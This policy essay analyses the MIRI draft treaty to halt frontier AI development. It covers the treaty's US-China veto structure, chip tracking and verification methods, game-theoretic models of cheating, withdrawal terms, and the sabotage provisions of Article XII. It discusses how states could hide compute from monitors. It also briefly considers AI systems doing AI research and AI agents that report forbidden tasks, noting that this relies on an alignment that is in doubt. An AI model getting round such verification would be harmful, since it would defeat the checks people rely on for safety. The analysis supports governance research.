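The MIRI draft addresses the problem of 1946 by giving both rivals a veto from the beginning. Under Article III, member states form a coalition with two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, though it can admit others. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites suspected of violations. All these decisions require consensus.

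The technical body does the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and controlling research. Either Council member can veto its decisions. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Council can recall the Director-General, presumably again by consensus, so neither government could do so alone. But both would have to agree to a second term, which gives a Director-General some reason not to offend either government during the first.

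Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects geopolitical realities. No agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and a small Council can change the rules more easily than a large one. The body would be neutral mainly in the sense that control of it is balanced between the two powers. Even the inspectors who approve training runs in the monitored range would represent the American and Chinese governments, and both sides would have to approve each run in writing.

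A consensus rule favours whatever happens when there is no agreement, and under this draft that varies a great deal:

| Decision | Result if either the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|
| Raising or lowering a compute threshold for good | The old threshold stays |
| Starting a training run of monitored size | The run does not start |
| Amending the agreement | The old text stays |
| Carrying out a challenge inspection | Nobody inspects the site |
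| Finding that a state broke the agreement | There is no finding |
| Adopting the budget | There is no agreed budget |

For training runs, the rule favours caution. It also prevents one government from loosening the limits under commercial pressure, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength. It is less helpful when better algorithms require tighter limits. When applied to inspections and findings, the rule protects whoever is cheating.

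### The veto in one's own case

Suppose American satellites pick up signs of a hidden data centre in western China, and Washington requests a challenge inspection. China is half of the Council and can refuse, in which case nobody inspects the site. If Washington then asks the Council to declare a violation, China can block that too. The United States could protect its own secret project in the same way, and either country could protect an ally. A Council member that attacked a foreign data centre, claiming to be preventing superintelligence, could also block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

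The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether an inspection goes ahead. Under the convention, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. A Council of two cannot copy the bar on voting, because if both states step aside, nobody is left to vote, and if only the accused does, the accuser decides alone. A larger Council could adopt it, but the United States and China would then have to let other countries send inspectors into their most sensitive sites, and the Soviet Union refused a similar loss of control in 1946.

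Negotiators could also remove some inspections from the Council's control. The draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one state, and part of that quota could become a right, with Washington and Beijing each able to demand a certain number of inspections without a vote. Each would probably use the right partly to gather intelligence, but this drawback would affect both equally.

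Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance independently, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. If China blocked an inspection, American analysts would still have their own evidence, the body's monitoring data and the fact of the refusal. The United States could also respond without a Council finding, with measures ranging from sanctions to force.

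The veto would therefore prevent a joint verdict, but the other side could still know what was happening and act. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that the veto probably had little strategic value in 1946, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The flaw in Article III is therefore less serious between the two Council members than it first appears, but it matters more to everyone else. If the United States accused China on the basis of secret intelligence and China denied it, the other members would have no impartial finding to go by. They would have good reason to want one, because American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 proved wrong.

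### Money and inspectors

Only Council members would pay for the body's regular budget, in shares they agreed among themselves, so the United States and China would bear the whole cost at first. The draft gives no figure for the budget or the number of inspectors. Since the Council adopts the budget by consensus, either government could cripple the body by refusing to agree on one, and Article III has no fallback. Keeping last year's budget in force until the Council agrees on a new one would remove much of this leverage. Contributions from all members would also help, although states that pay usually expect a vote.

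The international body may find it harder to recruit good inspectors than to raise money. Inspectors have to be able to read a company's training code and notice a method that is not on the approved list. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Inspectors do not need to be that good, but the best candidates would come from much the same group.

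The body could hire researchers more easily under a halt than under a conditional treaty. A halt would put many of them out of work, and the body could employ some. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent. Under a conditional treaty, AI companies would still be hiring and could outbid almost any public employer.

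Many inspectors would have former colleagues in the industry, know one company's secrets and possibly own shares in it. The body could require them to sell the shares and could keep them away from their old employers for some years. Such rules would make the staff more independent but shrink the pool of candidates. For challenge inspections, the draft also requires both the accused state and its accuser to approve the team. That should keep out obvious partisans, but a state with something to hide might object to the most competent people.

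### Taiwan and the states without a vote

Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would have to enter its factories, but China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a way around this diplomatic problem. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan could accept AI inspections in much the same way.

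The precedent is more encouraging about the legal form than about trust. China is one of many IAEA members, but it would be half of the new Council, and the technical body would have to pass all its information to Beijing, presumably including reports from inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan would probably insist on an exception, which would weaken the rule that both powers see everything.

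Other states would have little formal power. The Council could invite some of them to join its debates and give them sensitive information for that purpose, but they would not vote. All of them could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed on it. A company in France or India that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

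States might accept these terms because members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while the draft denies large-scale AI computing to non-members. Scher and colleagues expect states with military or economic weight to bargain over Council seats. But under a consensus rule, each new Council member would add a veto, so making the Council more representative would also make decisions harder to reach. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but one of the two powers could then be outvoted, which is what the Soviet Union feared.

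### Whether the body would concentrate power

Critics may fear that a body strong enough to restrain every AI developer would itself be dangerous. The technical body would know where the world's AI chips are, which research is forbidden and who can do it. Two governments would control the body, and one of them runs a one-party state.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. Their main reply, which they also give about tracking researchers, is that unrestricted development could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They add that the draft centralises functions only where necessary, and that states could limit the danger with narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared between several governments. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

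This is a good reply for an inspectorate under a halt, because such a body has no frontier AI of its own. Anyone who captured it would gain a great deal of information and the power to obstruct others, but no superintelligence. The reply is much weaker for a joint consortium, which would eventually hold the most capable AI systems in the world. The Atomic Development Authority's method of spreading its plants among countries would limit what a state gained by seizing one reactor, but it would not help much here, because a state that seized a single copy of an AI model would have the whole model. A consortium would need strong protection against its own managers and its host government before it built anything powerful, but Hausenloy and colleagues say far more about keeping outsiders out.

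### How the treaty would reach companies

A treaty binds states, so it reaches companies only through national law. In the MIRI draft, each state promises to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the limits. It must also create or empower a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, and pass whatever laws it needs to punish violations. The United States already has some suitable tools. Scher and colleagues cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions, and export rules that require American companies to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen.

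The United States does not yet have a regulator for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. The MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A treaty with a training cap would also need earlier controls, because the cap applies before the model exists.

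An international body will get much of its information from national agencies, so independence from companies has to begin at the national level. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This brings in outsiders, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it.

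Companies also try to influence the law itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic had circulated its own draft federal bill to lawmakers, and argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lawmakers need technical advice from developers, and a company may sincerely believe that its version is better. But if each government let its leading companies write the national rules, the treaty would depend on those companies' judgement of their own products, even if the inspectors were neutral.

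## How compliance would be checked

Verification means finding out whether other states are keeping an agreement. Under a treaty on frontier AI, it would have to be reliable enough for a government to stake its security on the result. It would also have to address the doubt raised by US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, quotes his remark.

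Most plans would check compliance by monitoring AI chips. States would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, gather large clusters in declared sites, check what the chips there are being used for, and search for hidden ones. The order matters because inspectors can't check how a chip is being used until it has been found.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it to a declared site and enter it in a register. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they are located together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than internet lines outside data centres can carry.

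Governments have good tools for this search within their own borders. They can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with several years of sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and offer owners money or cheap electricity to bring chips in. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought most of their chips from suppliers who kept records.

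None of this helps much against a government that leaves some of its own chips off the register. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Other states would probably start by looking at electricity use. One H100 draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need about seven megawatts before cooling. A site like that usually has its own substation, and its heat shows up in infrared images. A site with a thousand chips is much less conspicuous because it draws only about as much as a thousand homes, and one with 16 chips draws about as much as a short street.

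Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses the same number but acknowledges that it rests on a single piece of open research. That research shows that outsiders can find a site of this size, but not how small a site they could find, and few people have studied how well detection works when the owner is actively hiding the site. Intelligence services may do better than open researchers, but they have good reasons not to disclose it.

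### What sixteen chips can do

The line at 16 chips comes from a calculation about time. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Real training seldom gets more than half of a chip's top speed, so a developer who trains in 8-bit precision ends up with roughly 990 trillion useful operations a second. For 16 chips:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

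10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Larger clusters reach both thresholds sooner, in proportion to their size. The table sets these times beside Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each size is to find, and the date by which they expect authorities to have registered it:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by |
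|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Starting to be difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Nobody would look | Never |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips is the most awkward case, because nobody is sure that outsiders could find it and it could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, but their paperwork is unlikely to be reliable, and even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000.

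The last column also conflicts with the draft's text. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every cluster above 16 chips, while the plan in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. A state searching honestly would probably be in breach by the fifth month, and its rivals could not easily tell it from one hiding something. Separate deadlines for each cluster size would fix this. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines but worry that they would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

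The 16-chip threshold would also have to fall if research continued. Historically, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen to a third each year. At that rate, monitors would have to lower the threshold to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to keep it equally strict, and by then they would be registering hobbyists' computers.

### Following new chips and gathering the old ones

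New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 percent of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chipmaking. Monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

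The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for monitoring chip factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them. A chip's function is harder to recognise from the outside than a missile, but the unusually large amount of fast memory in current AI chips makes them easier to identify. The narrow supply chain is also less of an advantage in China, where companies are building their own, so foreign monitors would need to work inside Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

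Some of this checking could begin without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on exported American chips that officials could introduce in about a year. The checks would establish whether the chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is genuine, and whether anyone is using the chips for a forbidden purpose. The US Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help to monitor a future agreement. The checks would give a treaty useful experience to build on, but China would not consider them neutral, because they would cover American chips abroad and no chips in the United States.

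Under the MIRI draft, large data centres would mostly stay where they are, with the same owners and added monitoring. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until somebody certified its destruction. The number of sites should be manageable, since the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

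Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to check. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access there, and Scher and colleagues accept that states may find unequal treatment unfair. A state that wanted to cheat would also have a reason to call a site sensitive.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could switch from running a chatbot to training a forbidden model, so monitors have to check how it uses its chips. The simplest check is to confirm that the machines are off. Monitors can also inspect the cabling between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more data to pass between chips than inference does, so chips with slow connections can run existing models but cannot practically train large new ones. The MIRI draft does not consider current chips secure enough for remote monitoring, so it would begin with on-site inspectors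 and checks of this kind.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that could show more. They divide the task into four questions. Did the developer describe its work accurately? Does that work follow the rules? Do the descriptions account for everything the known data centres did? Does anyone have undeclared data centres? A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so a system is about as strong as its weakest check.

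After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. A complete version of each could in principle answer all four questions without the others:

| Layer | What exists | What is missing | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Several chip designers have released or announced versions | Features that a determined state could not break | Two to five years for secure versions |
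| Network taps that copy data passing between chips | Detailed proposals | Vetted devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version | Probably a few years |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Published methods for rerunning parts of a training run | Tests that are hard to fool, and computers that both sides trust | Probably a few years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long use in other fields | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal team | At short notice |
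| Interviews with staff | Long use in other fields | A reliable way to tell who is lying | At short notice |
| National intelligence | Already in operation | Findings that third countries can check | Already in use |

The chips themselves could supply the most complete evidence. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of each job, for example to confirm that a certain model came from certain code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put secret data into an agreed program and take out only the result. Lawfare explains that one side can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm the answer without seeing the data. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a test without learning how the company built it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted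 this technology with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

But the party under suspicion owns the chips and can spend as long as it likes attacking them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. New software can sometimes fix a flaw, but a flaw in the silicon usually remains until the chip is replaced. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

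Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides can agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check it. Suppose a developer declares all its jobs for the month. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of them on a separate computer that both sides have secured, and use power meters to estimate the total work the chips did. If the results match the declaration but the declared jobs account for only two thirds of the electricity, the inspectors know to ask about the rest. They would need a lot of equipment, perhaps one sensor per chip to keep the margin of error small.

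Random sampling reduces the amount of analysis inspectors have to do. If 1 percent of a developer's records are false, an inspector who checks 300 records at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance drops to about 26 percent. Sampling therefore catches large violations much more reliably than small ones.

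*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining sampling with network taps. The operator would have to commit to a fixed set of records before anyone chose which ones to examine, and the records would be examined on machines with no outside connection. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains in plain language a draft system for checking an adversary's data centres, and it ends by asking readers to help with the work, a sign of how young the field is.

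These methods are also meant for projects well above the MIRI draft's limit. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in three months, fifteen times what the draft allows. A system that caught every project of that size could still miss many smaller projects that the draft forbids. Chip features and network taps might work at smaller scales, but Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors would, because a small job's power use can fall within the margin of error.

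Even perfect monitoring would only show that a developer had obeyed the rule, and some rules are easier to check than others. Inspectors can check a limit on operations by counting them. A conditional treaty might instead require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mostly analyses compute thresholds, on the grounds that the present understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped for a useful discussion of safety cases. This limited understanding also makes a halt easier to verify than a conditional treaty, since two honest inspectors should get the same number of operations but might well disagree about a safety case.

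### How long the equipment might take

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. They can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which a treaty on frontier AI would need, but should be able to after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and build a jointly verified data centre that could analyse the results without exposing secrets.

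Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain hard to verify even after five years, because armed forces are unlikely to accept the inspections required. They also find that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

These conclusions rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency; algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given number of chips can do much more; armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work; and a treaty might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions. But spreading training over small data centres would weaken any plan that relies on satellites, and the MIRI draft would forbid research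 on that kind of training to prevent this.

The five years start only when serious work begins. Scher and colleagues cite a separate estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they hope technicians could adapt existing chips in one or two years after that. In late 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

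The most recent of these studies, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors. It discusses three complementary kinds of verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the ordinary meaning of these words, an auditor or inspector would provide oversight, a cryptographic record that a rival can check would be a proof, and monitoring equipment in a data centre would be infrastructure.

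Oversight of this kind could start soonest, since governments have inspected each other's weapons sites for decades, but nobody has tried it on a rival's frontier AI company. Cryptographic proofs already work for many smaller computations, and the low-trust system described above includes one type, the zero-knowledge proof, as a second choice in case it matures. Monitoring equipment needs the years of work that Harack and colleagues describe. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more developed than others, and that finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Researchers from the two sides wrote that paper together, which is encouraging, though it commits neither government to anything.

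The broad agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues. These researchers may well be right, but they are a small group, and most of what they propose has never been tested against a state trying to defeat it.

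A treaty could take effect before all the monitoring technology exists. Under the MIRI draft, if monitors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the chips stay off and inspectors confirm this. The owners would lose the use of their chips until better methods arrived. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons.

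### Looking for secret projects

The methods described so far mostly depend on cooperation from the state under inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) puts national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, in a separate group because they need little or no cooperation. The MIRI draft encourages states to use these means to investigate suspected violations, and forbids them to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately conceal sites. It takes this language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

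National technical means can reveal a new building or power line, but they seldom show what the computers inside are calculating. Harack and colleagues think such one-sided methods have limited use for checking rules about computation. States would also need information from people who work on the projects.

Large AI projects need a lot of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, without counting most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 95 percent. If only 30 know, it is 26 percent. The real figures would be lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them, and they would not decide independently. Baker and colleagues warn that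 automation could shrink these teams further. They suggest that developers might train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them, but that would rely on those systems being aligned, which is in doubt.

Article X of the MIRI draft tries to protect whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against them and their families, cancels any contract that would silence them, sets up channels for anonymous reports and obliges states to offer asylum. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no explicit protection of this kind. The draft leaves out payments to whistleblowers because a government might think a rival was paying its citizens to defect. The government would probably see the asylum offer in much the same way, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would be taking a very large risk whatever the treaty promised. An American engineer on a classified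 project would also have reason to hesitate.

Regular interviews could help, since an employer cannot easily identify who disclosed something if everyone has spoken to an inspector. The draft lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The researcher's own government may sit in to prevent misconduct, but its presence would discourage frank answers. The two countries could place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

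Forbidden research is probably the easiest violation to hide. A training run needs many chips, but a new idea for a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such restrictions and warns that work on verification could also guide people trying to evade them.

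### Challenge inspections

When satellites or informants identify a suspicious site, inspectors need to visit it. In the MIRI draft, any state can request a challenge inspection, although the United States or China can veto it. If the Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

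Inspections should work reasonably well for hardware. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers of the usual eight chips each, and anyone who walks into the room can see that it is a data centre. Inspectors would find it harder to prove what the servers had been used for, because an operator can delete files much faster than it can move racks. But a hidden cluster of more than 16 chips would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not always need to prove how it had been used.

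The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea of challenge inspections, is a discouraging precedent. In the first 25 years after it came into force in 1997, no member requested such an inspection, even though the United States accused several members, including Syria and Russia, of breaking the rules. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating. But a request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may have exposed a secret source, and the accused can respond with a request of its own.

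Routine inspections have a much better record than challenge inspections. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, and neither state had to accuse the other to send them. That record favours giving each side a quota of inspections by right, to use routinely. Challenge inspections would still be useful in the rare case where a state had strong evidence and was willing to say so.

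### When running a model is the danger

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. Their monitoring plan depends heavily on this judgement. If only training is dangerous, a declared data centre can run any existing model for any customer, and inspectors can rely largely on slow cables to prevent training. They named the automation of AI development as one point at which controls on training would no longer be enough.

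That judgement is less sound now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that AI models were increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research.

A treaty that rations computation would be less effective if AI systems could choose more informative experiments. If each experiment gave a developer twice as much information, the developer could learn twice as much with the same permitted chips. Many useful experiments also use less than 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft requires no approval below that threshold.

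Inspectors would therefore need to know which model a data centre is running and what people are using it for. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a group that builds verification tools, gives the example of a company that might have to prove that the model it uses for internal AI research is a particular one that has passed certain tests. The low-trust system with network taps could in principle check that a data centre runs only approved models, and match each step of their operation to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran.

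Identifying a model is easier than identifying what it is being used for. A request to make a training program faster could come from a student, a weather service or a company trying to build superintelligence. To tell them apart, a person, or more likely another AI system, would have to read many requests, and many of these would contain private or commercial secrets. AI companies already scan requests for signs of bioweapons work, but Scher and colleagues were unsure how complete that monitoring is. A company would also have less reason to look hard for forbidden research by its own staff.

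Small clusters also become a problem again. Sixteen chips are too few to finish a forbidden training run in a reasonable time, but they are more than enough to run an existing model. OpenAI designed its downloadable model gpt-oss-120B to fit on a single H100. Models that developers do not release for download, however, mostly run in large data centres that monitors could reach. The 16-chip threshold will be less useful if downloadable models become good at AI research.

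The MIRI draft's last resort is to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. Switching off chips used for training would mostly affect the companies that build new models, but switching off those used for inference could shut down services that many people and businesses use every day. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would find that easy to order.

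## How states would be held to the treaty

Detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator expects to be worse off as a result. No court or police force can compel the United States or China to obey a treaty, so compliance depends mostly on whether each government thinks it would gain by cheating.

### When cheating pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose either a careful pace of AI development or a faster one that neglects safety. Whichever builds AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both also lose an amount c, which represents dangers such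 as misuse, war and loss of control.

Leaving that cost aside, a country that switches from the careful pace to the fast one gains

g = (½ − x) × (A − B)

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so that g is 20. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much depends on c:

| What the two states do | One state's payoff if c is 10 | Its payoff if c is 50 |
|---|---|---|
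| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the other holds back | 70 | 30 |
| It holds back, the other races | 30 | −10 |
| Both race | 50 | 10 |

When c is 10, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with a payoff of 50 when it could have had 60. When c is 50, they are in an assurance game, and a state that breaks a joint agreement drops from 60 to 30. But racing is still the best reply to racing, so the two states could still get stuck in a race.

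The model also gives a rough idea of how good verification has to be. Let q be the chance, in one state's view, that the other is holding back. Racing gains the state g in either case, but it adds the loss c only if the other was holding back, since otherwise both would suffer that loss anyway. So restraint is the better choice when q is greater than g/c. With c at 50, a state needs to be more than 40 percent sure that its rival is holding back. With c at 25 it needs to be more than 80 percent sure, and with c at 10 even certainty is not enough.

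When c is 10, inspections therefore need to come with penalties. A state gains 10 by cheating on a rival that holds back, so if inspectors catch cheating half the time, the penalty has to exceed 20. The penalty also has to take effect before the project succeeds, because a government that controlled a superintelligence might not care about sanctions.

The model assumes that both governments judge the prize and the danger the same way. If Washington put c at 10 and Beijing put it at 50, Washington would race, and Beijing's best reply would be to race too. The model also assumes that someone eventually builds AGI, so holding back in the model is more like a conditional treaty than a halt.

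Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with both countries earning something from AI along the way. If each country in the prisoner's dilemma above fixes its policy in advance, whether restraint is stable depends partly on the chance that a round passes without anyone reaching AGI. If that chance is 90 percent, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 1.1 points more per round than racing does. If it is 50 percent, restraint has to earn 10 points more. Trade benefits and sanctions could provide a small advantage for years, but they would be much less likely to provide a large one when leaders thought they were close to winning.

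### From a complaint to a penalty

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out the procedure for complaints. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can ask for more documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection.

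If the Council then finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or force. Taking the hardware is probably the best penalty, because it both punishes cheating and removes the means to do it. But the state would have to hand it over, and a government willing to do that was probably not determined to break out of the treaty.

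Whether five days is fast enough depends on what the suspect is building. Ten thousand H100s could finish four training runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due. Those runs would break the treaty but might well be harmless. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips nearly four months, which would leave time to investigate and respond. With 100,000 chips it would take 12 days, and the procedure could easily take longer.

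Scher and colleagues hope that these short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act alone. Most members could expect a ruling, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. In a dispute between those two, Article XI therefore provides a way to talk before taking harsher action. The Council could refer a case to the United Nations, as the chemical weapons body can, but both countries also have a veto in the Security Council.

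### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a common formula in arms control. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it must help the other members confirm that it will not be able to build dangerous AI after leaving. This includes removing its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disabling them. After it leaves, other states may still sabotage or attack any work it does towards superintelligence.

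These terms go further than any Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. The researchers want such terms because of cases like North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea continued its weapons programme.

Article XV requires the most from a state when it is least willing to cooperate. If the United States decided to leave because it believed China was cheating, it would have to dismantle most of its AI industry before it could respond, and it is hard to imagine a president doing that. An unhappy government would probably prefer to cheat secretly, or to leave without notice and keep its chips.

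Scher and colleagues mention some methods that rely less on goodwill, though the draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several states kept renewing their licences. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. A shutdown switch would make breakout much harder, but each government would be giving its main rival a way to cripple part of its economy during any serious dispute, including one over Taiwan.

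A more drastic option is to dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out of the treaty might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to stop it. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but this shortens the warning time.

### Sabotage and force under Article XII

As a last resort, Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules or is about to start. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or use its armed forces to destroy them. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

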